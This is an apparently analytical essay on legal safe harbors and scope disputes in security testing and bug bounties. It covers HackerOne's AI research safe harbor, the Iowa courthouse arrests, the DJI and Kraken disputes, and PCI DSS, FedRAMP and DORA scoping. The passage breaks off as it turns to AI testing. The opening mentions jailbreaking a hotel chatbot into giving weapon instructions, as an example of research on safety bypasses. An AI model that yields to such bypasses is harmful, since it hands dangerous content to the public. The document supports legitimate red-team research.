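Security policies don't fit AI systems well. Suppose a researcher persuades the hotel group's booking chatbot to produce instructions for making a weapon. She used the same chat window as every guest and didn't enter any forbidden area, so it isn't obvious that she found a "security flaw". She probably broke the chatbot's terms of use, though.

On January 20, HackerOne (2026) announced a second standard text for such cases, the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, which extends good-faith research to the "evaluation" of AI systems and to any "unintended outcome". HackerOne's guidance gives unintended outputs and safety bypasses as examples. Safety bypasses would include jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model produce what its safeguards are meant to refuse. A program can adopt either statement or both.

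The extension addresses a gap in the Justice Department's policy, which refers to a "security flaw or vulnerability". Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, said that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research", according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*. HackerOne had asked the department for further guidance. Academics had also proposed safe harbors for AI research, including in Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*.

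In several places, though, the AI text gives researchers less protection than the older one. The company exempts them from its terms only "on a limited basis", without explaining in the statement what that means. It protects research "reported to us while this program is active", so a researcher who is still checking her results when the program closes may lose her protection. The company will vouch for her against third parties only if she asks and it has the information.

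The statement also lists conduct that may not qualify, such as withholding findings until someone pays, damaging systems unnecessarily, or taking sensitive data. It also lists reverse engineering, training or duplicating an AI system to build a competing product. Researchers who study a model may need to send it thousands of questions and record the answers, and someone copying it might do the same. Because the wording applies to work done for the purpose of creating a competitor, most academic research should be protected, but a researcher employed by a rival developer is less clearly protected.

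Another difficulty is that the text covers only AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls. If the hotel group's chatbot runs on a model rented from an AI developer, the group can authorize tests of its own instructions and settings, but perhaps not of the model. The researcher can't easily tell whether a bad answer came from the model or from the group's instructions and settings. Before adopting the statement, the group should ask the developer what testing it permits and publish the reply.

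Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act also restricts breaking software locks. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions, and security research has one. The Justice Department took its definition of good faith from the 2021 round. In the 2024 round, researchers asked for an exemption to study bias and other harmful behavior in AI models. The Librarian declined after the Copyright Office concluded that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from the companies' control of their own platforms.

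The Copyright Office had a point, since an exemption from section 1201 would not stop a company from closing a researcher's account. But its refusal to grant one leaves some doubt about work that involves bypassing a safeguard and isn't clearly security research. In January 2026, HackerOne's guidance still recommended an AI exemption. A company's promise not to sue over bypassed protections removes some of this doubt, but only for research on that company's systems.

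### Protection by statute

A few countries protect researchers by law, so that their protection doesn't depend on each company's goodwill. Belgium's cybersecurity law of April 2024 lets people look for flaws in most systems without the owner's permission. They must mean no harm, do no more than necessary to confirm the flaw, and report it promptly to the owner and the national cybersecurity center. They also need the center's agreement before publishing.

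Portugal added an exemption to its cybercrime law in December 2025. The exemption has similar conditions and also rules out some methods, including phishing and denial-of-service attacks. Researchers may not seek financial gain beyond their normal professional pay. This could be a problem for bounty hunters, because it isn't obvious whether a bounty counts as normal pay.

Both laws reduce the legal force of a client's scope, because the researcher's legal position depends mainly on how carefully she behaved. A company that leaves a weak server off its list would therefore find it harder to treat a careful report about that server as a crime. But a Belgian law cannot protect a researcher from prosecution in another country if the server is located there, and she may not know where it is.

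The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 had no comparable defense in December 2025, when the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was considering one. Testers who are charged cannot rely on a defense that is only under consideration, so written permission is still the sensible course in the UK.

### How much safe harbor matters to hunters

The best evidence on what researchers want is now rather old. *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty* (Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues, 2023) reports two surveys and interviews with 24 bug hunters. In the first survey, which ran from May to December 2019, 56 hunters listed the factors that affected their decisions. In the second, 159 hunters rated the 54 factors that resulted.

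To rank the factors, Akgul and colleagues did not average the ratings, because the gap between "very" and "extremely" important may differ from the gap between "moderately" and "very". They looked only at which of two factors a hunter rated higher, and gave each factor a score, π, that best explained those comparisons:

probability that a hunter prefers factor *j* to factor *k* = π*j* / (π*j* + π*k*)

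If one factor scored 0.04 and another 0.02, for example, the model would predict that two-thirds of hunters prefer the first.

Legal safe harbors were important to bug hunters in several contexts, but scope was the top factor that distinguished one program from another. Hunters used scope to judge how likely they were to find a flaw. Overall, the most important benefits of bug hunting were rewards and opportunities to learn, and the worst difficulties were slow responses and disputes with companies. Adding a safe harbor to a very narrow program is therefore unlikely to attract many hunters.

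Hunters may feel differently now. The researchers recruited most of the second group by contacting people with public reports from the first half of 2020, so many of the answers probably predate both *Van Buren* and the Justice Department's policy. Those changes could have made hunters less anxious about the law, or more aware of the value of a safe harbor.

The choice of participants probably also made legal protection look less important than it is. Nearly everyone in the study was already hunting for bugs, and most of the second group had put their names to published reports. People who avoided bug hunting because they feared a lawsuit were unlikely to receive the questionnaire. It would be better to ask security professionals who have never sent a report to a bounty program why they haven't.

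## Disputes over what the tester was allowed to do

A safe harbor doesn't help much if the client and tester disagree about what the tester was allowed to do. A clearer sentence in the rules might have prevented each of the following disputes. In 2015, Facebook and a researcher disagreed about how far he could go after finding a flaw. In 2017, the drone maker DJI offered rewards for finding flaws without specifying which of its systems were covered. In 2019, Iowa's state courts hired testers to break into a building that belonged to a county. In 2024, a security firm reported a flaw in a cryptocurrency exchange after using it to withdraw nearly $3 million.

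### Authority: the Dallas County courthouse

Iowa's court administrators hired Coalfire, a Colorado security firm, to test the courts' computers and buildings. *Plaintiffs' Statement of Facts in Resistance to Motion for Summary Judgment* (DeMercurio and Wynn, 2026) gives the testers' side of what followed, much of it based on police video. The rules of engagement allowed "physical attacks", including lockpicking, at the Dallas County courthouse. The client asked Coalfire not to warn local police, and court employees signed a letter that the testers could show to anyone who stopped them.

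Shortly after midnight on September 11, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn found a courthouse door unlocked. They closed it so it locked, then opened it by slipping a plastic cutting board through the crack, according to an account that KrebsOnSecurity quotes. They set off the alarm and waited for the police. At 12:41 a.m. they handed over their letter. A sergeant called one of the people who had signed it, and 12 minutes later he told his colleagues that the two men were "good to go".

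Then Sheriff Chad Leonard arrived. He told the testers that the building belonged to the county, not the courts, and in less than a minute ordered an officer to arrest them. They spent about 20 hours in jail on charges of burglary and possessing burglary tools, and their bonds rose from $5,000 to $50,000 each.

The county had serious reasons to object. Iowa's counties own and guard the courthouses and provide space in them for the state courts (Associated Press, 2019). Other county offices shared the Dallas County building, and nobody had told Sheriff Leonard about the test. He told state senators that his deputies could have killed two strangers in the dark. In an email quoted in *Coalfire CEO Tom McAndrew statement* (McAndrew, 2019), he wrote that the state "had no authority to authorize a break-in".

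The courts did not support the testers either. A week after the arrests, the court administrators said that they and Coalfire "had different interpretations of the scope of the agreement", in a statement reproduced in Security Boulevard's *The Beans, Shall We Say, Have Been Spilt* (2019). The table lists the main differences. The officials' side comes mostly from the Iowa Legislative Services Agency's *Senate Committee on Government Oversight Meeting* (2019), a nonpartisan summary of an October hearing.

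| Question | The testers and Coalfire | County or court officials |
|---|---|---|
| Who could permit entry? | The courts, which had named the building | The county, which owned and guarded it |
| At what hours? | From 6 p.m. to 6 a.m. | From 6 a.m. to 6 p.m., unless the courts approved other hours |
| Could the testers open a locked door? | Yes, because the rules allowed lockpicking | Court officials expected lockpicks only in secure areas that the courts controlled. The sheriff said the testers had forced the door |
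| What did they do to the alarm? | Set it off on purpose to test the response | The sheriff said they had tried to turn it off |

The two sides gave opposite halves of the day as the permitted hours. The testers read the phrase "during the day and evening" as 6 p.m. to 6 a.m. in Mountain Time, which is Colorado's time zone and not Iowa's. They have the better evidence on this point, though. They had already entered the state's Judicial Branch Building after hours and left a business card on a desk, and a court employee congratulated them by email the next morning. The email came the day before the arrests, so at least one official knew they were working at night.

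Coalfire was less careful about ownership. Tom McAndrew, its chief executive, told KrebsOnSecurity that the firm hadn't known the state owned some things and the county others. But court officials told the senators that they had informed Coalfire in 2015, during an earlier contract, that the courts did not control the courthouses. They conceded they might not have repeated this in 2019. Coalfire drafted the new contract, and no lawyer for the courts reviewed it.

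Faegre Baker Daniels, a law firm the court officials hired to investigate, found the contract ambiguous, according to a second Associated Press report (2019). The firm thought the courts could probably manage security in courtrooms, jury rooms and judges' chambers, but found their authority over the rest of a courthouse unclear. It found no deception or ill intent by Coalfire or the administrators.

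Prosecutors reduced the charges to trespass in late October and dropped them on January 30, 2020. The testers sued the county and its sheriff, Chad Leonard, and settled for $600,000 on January 21, 2026, according to their lawyer's announcement, *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard* (The Civil Rights Lawyer, 2026). A settlement ends a lawsuit without a ruling on who was right, so *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026) claims too much when it says the settlement "confirms" that their work was authorized. Leonard still insisted that the testers had acted illegally, according to Reason's *Brickbat* (2026).

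The county seems right that somebody should have asked it first. But that was a complaint against the courts and Coalfire, and the sheriff could have made it without jailing two men whose employer and client his own sergeant had already confirmed. This sentence would have brought the problem out before the test:

> Testers may enter the Dallas County courthouse only after the county, which owns and guards it, signs this page. The signature permits them to enter at night by picking or slipping a lock.

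The test could still have surprised the deputies on duty, since the sheriff didn't have to tell them. If the county had refused, the courthouse would have gone into the exclusion log and the testers would have moved on to another site. McAndrew said Coalfire would probably insist in future on telling law enforcement before testing public buildings.

Iowa's response was much broader. In October 2019 the state's chief justice banned testers from breaking into any courthouse or entering one after hours, and required a lawyer to review every testing contract. The legal review makes sense, but the ban stops testers from checking whether a courthouse door is unlocked at midnight, as DeMercurio and Wynn had found this one.

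### Depth: Wesley Wineberg and Instagram

In 2015 Wesley Wineberg, who worked for the security company Synack, followed up a tip about an exposed Instagram server. He found a flaw that could let an attacker run code on the server, and he reported the flaw to Facebook, Instagram's owner, through its bounty program, according to Engadget's *Facebook accuses bug hunter of unethical behavior* (2015).

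Wineberg and Facebook agreed that the flaw was real but disagreed about how much further he went. According to Threatpost's summary of his account, he reached Instagram's source code, the private keys for its website, the keys that sign login cookies, and employee accounts. He called the result "Instagram's Million Dollar Bug". Naked Security's *Facebook spars with researcher who says he found "Instagram's Million Dollar Bug"* reports that Facebook offered him $2,500 and said that several people had found the same flaw.

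Alex Stamos, Facebook's chief security officer, accepted the report of the first flaw as legitimate. According to eWeek, he objected to what he called the "unnecessary pivot" into Instagram's Amazon cloud storage and downloading data from it. Facebook also accused Wineberg of deliberately withholding bugs and information, SecurityWeek reported.

Wineberg said that Facebook had tried to intimidate him and had threatened his job. Stamos confirmed that he had contacted Synack's chief executive but denied threatening legal action or asking for Wineberg to be fired. Both accounts could be largely true, because a researcher can reasonably feel threatened when the security chief of a very large company complains to his boss, even if the chief makes no explicit threat.

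Facebook seems to have had the better argument about the data, because its engineers could have traced the keys themselves without an outsider downloading anything. There was still some reason to go deeper. If Wineberg had reported only that he could run code on one server, Facebook might have repaired that server and left the keys where the next intruder could use them.

To avoid paying more for a more dramatic break-in, a useful rule has to deal with the reward as well as the stopping point:

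> Once you have run one harmless command on our server, stop and report it. Do not use any password or key you find there. We will base your reward on what our engineers conclude an attacker could have reached.

Researchers would have to trust the company's engineers to be honest about the damage. The company could make this easier by sending the finder a short account of the engineers' conclusions, so she can challenge it if they missed something.

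### Undefined terms: DJI's bounty

DJI announced its bounty program in late August 2017, with rewards of $100 to $30,000 (Meyer, 2017, *Drone-Maker DJI Wants You to Find Its Weak Spots*). According to SecurityWeek, DJI had not clarified which of its systems were in scope, so hunters began looking for flaws without knowing where they were allowed to look.

Kevin Finisterre, a drone researcher, found that DJI had accidentally published some of its encryption keys on GitHub. He also saw customers' flight logs, passports and driver's licenses on a DJI server. Some of the logs came from accounts linked to government and military domains, according to Techdirt's *Drone-Maker DJI Offers Bug Bounty Program, Then Threatens Bug-Finder With The CFAA* (2017).

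Greg S writes in *Security researcher gives up $30,000 bug bounty* that, by Finisterre's account, DJI first confirmed that the program covered his finding. Gizmodo Australia reports that DJI told him at different times that the finding qualified and that it didn't, and eventually offered him the top reward of $30,000. DJI then sent a contract that he had to sign to collect the money.

Finisterre said the contract gave researchers no protection and that DJI had threatened him with the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. At least four lawyers told him that signing would be extremely risky, and he expected to pay several thousand dollars for one who could make the agreement safe, according to PetaPixel's *Man Finds DJI Customer Data Exposed, Gets Threat and Rejects $30K Bounty* (2017). He turned down the reward and published an 18-page account instead.

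Lillian (2017), in *DJI Data Security Debacle Ensues from Bug Bounty Program*, reported that DJI accused the researcher of accessing sensitive information without authorization and called him a hacker in a public statement. The company had an argument, since its customers had not agreed to let a stranger look at their passports. But DJI had invited people to find flaws that exposed customers' data, without telling them where to look or when to stop. It had also offered its highest reward for his work, which is hard to explain if it considered that work an unlawful intrusion.

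The timing made the dispute worse. Finisterre had already sent DJI a 31-page report describing what he had seen. DJI therefore had both the information it wanted and a written admission that he had looked at its customers' documents, while he had neither the money nor a promise that DJI wouldn't sue. A program should settle its legal terms before anyone sends a report:

> We authorize research that follows these rules on the systems listed here, and anyone who has followed them can collect a reward without signing another agreement.

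DJI could still have asked for time to fix the flaw before Finisterre published it, but it would have had to put that condition in the public rules, where he could have read it before deciding whether to take part.

### Amount and return: Kraken and CertiK

On June 9, 2024, the cryptocurrency exchange Kraken received a report of a flaw that let people start a deposit and receive the money without completing it. Kraken fixed the flaw in 47 minutes. It later disclosed that someone had used the flaw to take nearly $3 million from the exchange's own treasury, according to The Block's *Kraken discloses it was exploited for nearly $3 million* (2024).

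According to SC Media's *CertiK researchers accused of stealing $3M before reporting crypto bug*, Kraken's security chief, Nick Percoco, said the researcher who reported the flaw had shared it with two other people, who used it to make large withdrawals. DL News reported that the withdrawals went on for five days. Percoco said security firms aren't supposed to exploit a flaw for that long or for that much money.

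Kraken hadn't named the firm. CertiK, which checks the security of cryptocurrency projects, identified itself the same day and said it was returning the funds, according to The Block's *CertiK says it found Kraken's bug and is transferring the funds back* (2024). CertiK also accused Kraken of threatening CertiK employees.

The companies then disagreed about what CertiK owed. The Defiant's *CertiK Returns $3 Million to Kraken Amid Controversy for Holding Funds Hostage* gives CertiK's figures for both sides:

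| Currency | CertiK said it returned | CertiK said Kraken requested |
|---|---|---|
| Ether | 734 | 475 |
| USDT, a coin pegged to the dollar | 29,000 | 907,000 |
| Monero | 1,021 | 1,089 |
| MATIC | None listed | 155,818 |
| **Approximate value** | **$2.7 million** | **$2.8 million** |

The dollar values in the article add up to fairly close totals, so much of this disagreement was about which coins had moved. Percoco later confirmed that CertiK had returned the money, except for a "small amount" lost to fees, according to Blockworks' *Kraken's CSO confirms CertiK returned funds*.

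One can imagine a legitimate reason for large withdrawals, such as finding out how much a thief could take before an alarm went off. But that is a separate test, and the exchange should agree to it and set a limit first. A single small withdrawal is enough to show that the flaw exists. Any rule about this should include figures, because "no more than necessary" invites exactly this kind of argument:

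> To prove that a flaw lets you take money, make one withdrawal of no more than $10, report it the same day, and return the same coins to the address below within 24 hours, whether or not we have agreed on a reward.

The last condition also protects the finder. A researcher who holds millions of dollars while discussing a reward looks like an extortionist, even if she intends to return the money. Returning it first weakens her bargaining position, but keeping it while she negotiates could send her to prison.

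### Ways to settle a dispute

Phoning a named contact is the quickest way to settle a dispute, and in Iowa a call satisfied the deputies within minutes. The contact usually wants the test to go well, which gives the tester some leverage. But a contact can speak only for the client. Andrew Shirley, the court employee who had vouched for the testers, spoke to the sheriff twice more that night and insisted that they were doing their job, but the sheriff still did not accept that the courts could permit a test of a county building.

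A contact's support may also weaken over time. By October, the courts' IT staff were telling senators they believed the testers had exceeded the contract. A tester who receives approval by telephone should ask for it in writing the same day, before the contact has a reason to regret giving it.

Mediation by a bounty platform is better suited to questions such as whether a finding qualifies for a reward. It could have helped Finisterre when DJI kept changing its answer. But the finder has little leverage because the company is the platform's customer. In Daniel's dispute with Zendesk, the mediator mostly repeated the triager's reading of the rules. A mediator also can't bind a prosecutor or the owner of a third-party server.

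An outside expert can be both quick and fair. Faegre Baker Daniels reported within a month of the arrests, and the testers could cite its finding that Coalfire had not acted with ill intent. But one side had hired the firm, and its conclusions were not binding. The trespass charges lasted for more than three months after its report. A tester would have much more leverage if both sides chose the expert before the test and agreed to accept the decision.

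Going to court allowed DeMercurio and Wynn to obtain sworn testimony, which the other routes could not provide. Under questioning, the sheriff conceded that he had not spoken to any state employee before he ordered the arrests, and that he had taken the matter personally. That evidence gave the county good reason to settle rather than go to trial.

It still took more than six years, and only the county and the sheriff were defendants. The testers' lawyer said that the judicial branch, whose contract had caused much of the trouble, was immune to such lawsuits. McAndrew told KrebsOnSecurity that the arrests would stay in a federal database even without the charges. The two men had an employer that arranged lawyers and posted their $100,000 bond, whereas a bounty hunter working alone would have had to find that money herself.

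Researchers also use publicity, as Finisterre and Wineberg did. It costs little and puts pressure on a company that cares about its reputation, but it can end any chance of a reward and make the company more hostile. A confidentiality agreement removes this leverage, so a researcher should sign one only after the two sides have settled everything else.

For hired testers, the best time to choose a method is before they start, when both sides still want the contract. The rules of engagement could include this:

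> If we disagree about whether these rules allowed something, testing stops, and a lawyer we have both named decides within 14 days at the client's expense. The client also pays for the tester's legal defense if anyone takes action over work the client approved in writing.

The lawyer's decision would not bind a sheriff, but the promise to pay for a defense would give the client a strong financial reason to find out who owns the building.

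## Tests whose scope the client does not decide alone

The hotel group's insurer can ask for a better summary letter, but it can't make the group test the passport server. Some relying parties have more power. Card companies can stop a business from taking card payments, a government can refuse to buy a cloud service, and a financial regulator can order a bank to run a test. All three have used that power to set part of the scope themselves.

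### Payment cards: following the data

A council founded by the card companies writes the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), now in version 4.0.1, which applies to businesses that handle card payments. Under the standard, a business traces where card data goes. Every system that stores, processes or transmits the data belongs to the "cardholder data environment" and is in scope, as are other systems that could affect the data's security.

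Suppose the hotel group traces a card number from its booking page to its payment server and on to the bank. It then finds that some guests email their card details to reception and receptionists leave the messages in the inbox. The email server is then in scope too, whether or not the group wanted to test it.

To leave a system out, an organization has to isolate it. The PCI Security Standards Council says a system is out of scope only if an attacker who took it over could not affect the security of the cardholder data environment. PCI DSS version 4.0.1 changed the wording in many places from the security of the environment to the security of the data itself, according to the Council's *PCI DSS v4.0 to v4.0.1 Summary of Changes*. This makes it harder to argue that a system is harmless merely because it sits outside the environment.

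A firewall or similar barrier usually provides the isolation, and the standard requires a penetration test of that barrier. Cloudaware's *11.4.5 If segmentation is used to isolate the CDE from other networks*, which reproduces the requirement, calls for testing every barrier in use at least every 12 months and after any change. The testers might start on one of the hotel group's old marketing sites and try to reach the payment server, but they don't have to look for flaws in the marketing site itself.

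The standard requires the client to prove that an exclusion is justified. Readers of an ordinary exclusion log have to trust the client's reason, but here the reason is a claim about the network that testers can check.

The barrier can still fail between tests. Suppose an employee opens a gap in the firewall to move a backup and forgets to close it. If this is equally likely to happen on any day of the year, the gap will stay open for six months on average before the next annual test. The PCI Security Standards Council's *How often must service providers test penetration testing segmentation controls* explains that service providers, which handle card data for other businesses, have to test their barriers every six months, so their average would be three months. The rule about testing after a change should catch the gap sooner, but only if the employee reports the change.

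The business itself still maps where the card data goes. It must document and confirm its scope at least once a year and after significant changes, according to Kroll's *The Impact of PCI DSS 4.0 on Organizational Penetration Testing Strategies*. An outside assessor may review the map, but many smaller businesses assess themselves, and a qualified employee may carry out the barrier tests. The standard protects only card data, so it does not cover the guests' passports.

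### Federal cloud services: the required attack routes

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) assesses cloud services before US agencies use them. Its approach used to be the most prescriptive of the four in this section. In its penetration-test guidance, FedRAMP (2022) made six attack routes mandatory:

- **From outside to the company.** Testers send fake emails to the provider's system administrators and to managers who could influence them.
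- **From outside to the cloud service.** Testers attack the service from the public internet.
- **From a customer to the provider's controls.** Testers log in with the most powerful account a customer can have and try to reach the systems that the provider uses to run the service.
- **From one customer to another.** Testers receive two full customer accounts and try to break into one from the other.
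- **From a mobile app to the service.** This route applies only if the provider offers an app.
- **From software on the customer's machines to the service.** Testers include any installed component that customers need.

The guidance also settled some common disputes about methods. Testers had to use the live system, not a copy, for the attack on the provider's controls. Providers had to let the fake emails past their spam filters, since the purpose was to test the employees.

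A provider could ask the authorizing official, the federal official who accepts the risk of using the service, to approve leaving out a mandatory route. The testers then had to justify the omission in the test plan and the report, and they could record a refusal as a high-risk finding. Questions about an omission could also delay the authorization, so a provider eager to start selling had a good reason not to request one.

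A fixed list can also have gaps. According to Coalfire, the firm whose testers were arrested in Iowa, the 2022 revision dropped an attack route from the provider's corporate network to its management systems. Coalfire says this attack was "always a challenge to coordinate". That is a poor reason to stop testing for it, since a real attacker using a stolen employee laptop would not need to coordinate with anyone.

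### What FedRAMP's overhaul kept

FedRAMP launched its Consolidated Rules for 2026 in June 2026, and the new text on penetration testing omits the six routes. The earlier wording, reproduced in Cloudaware's *CA-8 Penetration Testing (L)(M)(H)*, required providers to test at least annually and consult the penetration-test guidance. The FedRAMP control now lets the organization decide how often to test and which systems to test. It also refers to the rules in FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026), which mention penetration testing as one of several techniques, along with scanning and bug bounties. Those rules become compulsory on December 7, 2026, with a grace period until March 7, 2027.

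Elevate, a firm that prepares providers for assessment, interprets the new rules in *FedRAMP Penetration Testing* to mean that the provider defines the scope and no longer works from a fixed list. That seems right, although FedRAMP doesn't appear to have formally withdrawn the 2022 guidance. The guidance isn't listed in FedRAMP's archive of superseded documents, which are kept for reference only (FedRAMP, 2026). A provider should ask the agency it hopes to sell to whether it still expects the six routes to be tested.

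The overhaul kept a firm rule about which systems the assessment covers. FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026) requires providers to include everything likely to handle federal customer data or to affect its confidentiality, integrity or availability, an approach similar to the card standard's. But the provider works out what meets that description. FedRAMP also no longer covers mobile apps and other programs that agencies install and the provider doesn't fully manage. It still covers the servers they connect to, so the change affects testing for flaws in the apps more than testing for attacks that arrive through them.

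FedRAMP has reasonable grounds for the new approach. It had criticized its earlier monitoring for effectively requiring only periodic scans, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). The new rules recommend that providers check samples of similar machines every day in the most demanding class of certification, and every week in a less demanding one. Daily checks might catch a flaw that appears the day after an annual penetration test ends. FedRAMP also says the overhaul removed many "hidden requirements" that mostly did not improve security.

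Testing the attack from one customer to another was a different sort of requirement, because agencies share cloud services with strangers and automated scans are bad at finding out whether one customer can read another's files. FedRAMP's new text no longer requires providers to test for this, though careful ones still will. The payment card standard still requires companies that host many customers to test the separation between them every six months, according to WithPCI's *A1.1.4 The effectiveness of logical separation controls used to separate customer environments*. FedRAMP could restore this one attack route without bringing back the other five.

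Another change could make tests weaker. The 2022 guidance told providers to let testers past their web firewalls to examine the service behind them. The new rules advise providers not to weaken security to make an assessment easier. A provider could cite that advice to keep its firewall up during the test, and an agency would learn very little about the service itself if the firewall stopped the testers.

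Agencies may also receive less detail about what the testers left out. FedRAMP no longer requires a separate assessment plan or report, according to its *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026). Instead, the assessor gives the provider a summary, including any failures or disputes, which the provider puts in its own security record. The underlying control, in FedRAMP's *Assessment, Authorization, and Monitoring*, still requires that the authorizing official approve the plan beforehand and that agency customers get the results. An agency can also ask for additional assessment or the traditional documents, and should do so if it cares about the customer-to-customer attack.

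GovRAMP, a similar program for state and local governments, still sets out attack paths in its *Penetration Testing Requirements Guide* (2020). It reissued the guide in March 2026 but changed only the branding, so the reissue doesn't show that GovRAMP considered FedRAMP's new approach and rejected it.

### Federal websites: a deadline

Under CISA's Binding Operational Directive 20-01, each agency chose the order in which its systems entered the scope, but CISA set the pace and the deadline for covering them all. An agency had 180 days from September 2, 2020, to publish a policy with its first system in scope. It then had to add at least one more by day 270 and every 90 days after that, and had to cover every internet-accessible system within two years.

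The gradual part of this timetable required very little, so widening the scope depended almost entirely on the final deadline. An agency that did the minimum would have made six additions by day 720, giving it seven systems in scope and ten days to add everything else. The Department of Commerce, where auditors later counted 86 websites, would have had 79 left. Starting small is still sensible, since an agency with no experience of outside reports needs time to learn how to handle them.

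Someone also has to check that a deadline is met. The audit that found 22 of those websites missing came out more than three years after this one had passed. Nobody outside an agency has to approve its list, and the agency doesn't have to explain what it leaves out. But anyone can read the policy, and a researcher who finds an unlisted government website can complain about it. This is an advantage over a penetration test, whose scope outsiders rarely see.

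The directive covers only internet-accessible systems, and agencies can still limit researchers' methods, as Commerce did when it restricted their tools.

### EU financial firms: a regulator validates the scope

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks and other financial firms that regulators select to undergo a threat-led penetration test at least every three years. This is a red-team test of live critical functions, based on intelligence about likely attackers. The method follows TIBER-EU, a framework that the European Central Bank published in 2018 and revised in 2025 to match DORA.

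Scoping starts with the functions that count as critical or important under the Act. For a bank, these might include making payments and letting customers log in. Article 26 requires the test to cover "several or all" of them. The bank identifies the systems behind each function, including any it has outsourced, and proposes which functions to test. The regulator must then validate the scope.

Under detailed rules that the European Commission adopted in 2025, the bank's proposal must list all nine functions. If the bank wants to test only three, it must give a reason for leaving out each of the other six. The regulator therefore reads a complete exclusion log before the test begins, when it can still object. The attack itself lasts at least twelve weeks, much longer than the hotel group's 20 tester-days.

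The Act also addresses the problem that kept the hotel group's passport server out of its test. If a supplier runs the bank's payment system, the bank must take steps to ensure that the supplier takes part. Contracts for critical functions must oblige suppliers to cooperate in these tests. The supplier still has to agree, but it does so in the contract, when it wants the bank's business. If a test could harm the supplier's other customers, the supplier can itself hire the tester for a joint test covering several financial firms.

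The weak point is the list of critical functions, because the bank draws it up. The Act defines such a function as one whose disruption would materially impair the firm's finances, services or legal compliance, which leaves room for judgment. A regulator also knows much less about the bank's systems than the bank does, so it can ask why the test leaves out a listed function but may not notice one that the bank never listed.

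### The four arrangements compared

FedRAMP appears twice in the table because the 2022 guidance and the 2026 rules differ so much.

| Arrangement | Who proposes the scope | Who approves it | What the client cannot exclude | Who sees the exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS 4.0.1 | The business, by tracing card data | An outside assessor, or nobody if the business assesses itself | Systems that handle card data or could affect its security, and the barriers around them | The assessor, and sometimes the business's bank or the card companies |
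| FedRAMP, 2022 guidance | The provider and its testers | The authorizing official | Six attack routes, unless the official agrees | The authorizing official |
| FedRAMP, 2026 rules | The provider | The authorizing official approves the assessment plan | Systems likely to handle federal data or affect its security | FedRAMP and agency customers, as far as the provider's record shows them |
| BOD 20-01 | The agency | Nobody, though CISA sets the deadline | Any internet-accessible system, since September 2022 | Anyone who compares the public policy with the agency's systems |
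| DORA and TIBER-EU | The financial firm | The regulator | Outsourced systems merely because they are outsourced, or all but one critical function | The regulator, with a reason for each function left out |

In every row the client proposes the scope first, which is hard to avoid because only the client knows what systems it has. DORA gives outsiders the best chance to question an exclusion before the test. BOD 20-01 is the only arrangement that lets the general public do so, but the public has to find the exclusions itself.

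An insurer or a corporate customer could copy the EU's list of functions fairly easily. The travel agency that sells the hotel group's rooms could ask for a page that lists the group's main functions, shows which ones the testers covered, and gives a reason for each one they left out. The agency has less power than a regulator, but it could make the page a condition of renewing its contract.

### Narrowing the scope by changing the system

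Clients can still reduce the scope of these tests. For payment cards, the security vendor Strobes says that a smaller cardholder data environment leaves less that must be tested. Whether shrinking it improves security or only avoids testing depends on what the client changes.

Suppose the hotel group's 188 hosts all share one network with the payment server. A thief who breaks into any of them might reach the card data, so all 188 are in scope. At half a day each, testing them would take 94 tester-days. The group installs a firewall so that only 20 hosts (the booking, payment and staff systems) can reach the card data. Testing those takes 10 tester-days, and testing the firewall takes perhaps another two.

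The group has saved 82 days of testing, and its guests are safer. A thief who took over a marketing site used to be one step from the payment server, but now has to get through a firewall that testers have tried to breach. Deleting the card numbers from the receptionists' inbox is better still, because it leaves no numbers there to steal and may take the email server out of the cardholder data environment.

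Redrawing a data flow can remove some risks and leave others. The group could send guests to a payment company's website to enter their card details, so that no card number reaches the hotel's servers. That protects every past guest, because there is no longer a store of numbers to steal. But a thief who controls the booking site could send future guests to a fake payment page. The booking site can therefore still affect the security of card data, and the group should keep testing it.

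Other changes shrink the scope and leave the thief's job as easy as before:

- The hotel group installs the firewall but uses the same administrator password on both sides of it.
- A bank splits its payment service into five parts on paper and decides that none of them is critical by itself.
- An agency moves a web page to a contractor's server, so that the page no longer appears on its own list of systems.
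- A cloud provider turns part of its service into a program that agencies install themselves. The flaws in it are now outside FedRAMP, but the agencies still have them.

A change that takes a system out of scope improves security if it stops an attacker already inside that system from reaching something he could reach before. In that case, the smaller scope is a fair reward. Otherwise, the change has improved only the documentation.

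This test works less well when a client relies on someone else's results. The 2022 FedRAMP guidance let a provider that built its service on an already authorized cloud skip testing the layers underneath, as long as it justified what it was relying on. Testing the same layers again for every service would be wasteful. But a provider might leave a storage folder open because it assumed the cloud company had restricted access, so it should test those settings even if it doesn't test the underlying cloud.

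### Evidence on results

None of this shows that tests with an imposed scope find more serious flaws than tests whose scope the client picks alone, and there doesn't seem to be a published comparison for any of the four arrangements. Card-payment assessments go to banks and card companies, FedRAMP reports to agencies, and threat-led test results to regulators. These recipients all have good reasons to keep individual results private, but those reasons don't apply to totals across many tests.

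The best evidence is indirect and concerns disclosure programs. The Commerce audit shows that a binding deadline doesn't guarantee full coverage. The Defense Department, which CISA's directive doesn't cover, received few reports about the kinds of system it added to its program in 2021. But researchers who looked for flaws on public websites may have lacked the skills or interest to examine industrial control equipment. Hired testers with twelve weeks and a specific target might do much better.

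EU regulators are well placed to find out whether firms steer tests away from their worst systems, because they receive each firm's proposed scope and, later, a summary of what the testers found. When a regulator has made a firm add a function, it could compare the serious flaws found there with those in the functions the firm chose itself. If the added functions were consistently weaker, this would be good evidence of steering. The regulator could publish the totals for a few dozen tests without naming any firm.

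## How AI developers limit what outsiders may test

AI developers mostly decide for themselves which models outsiders may test, which dangers they may test for, and what they may publish. Developers face nothing as strict as the rule for threat-led tests of European banks, which requires a regulator to validate the scope before a test can start.

Suppose a researcher looks at the hotel group's chatbot, which runs on a rented model, and at the AI agents that some guests use to book rooms. She finds three problems:

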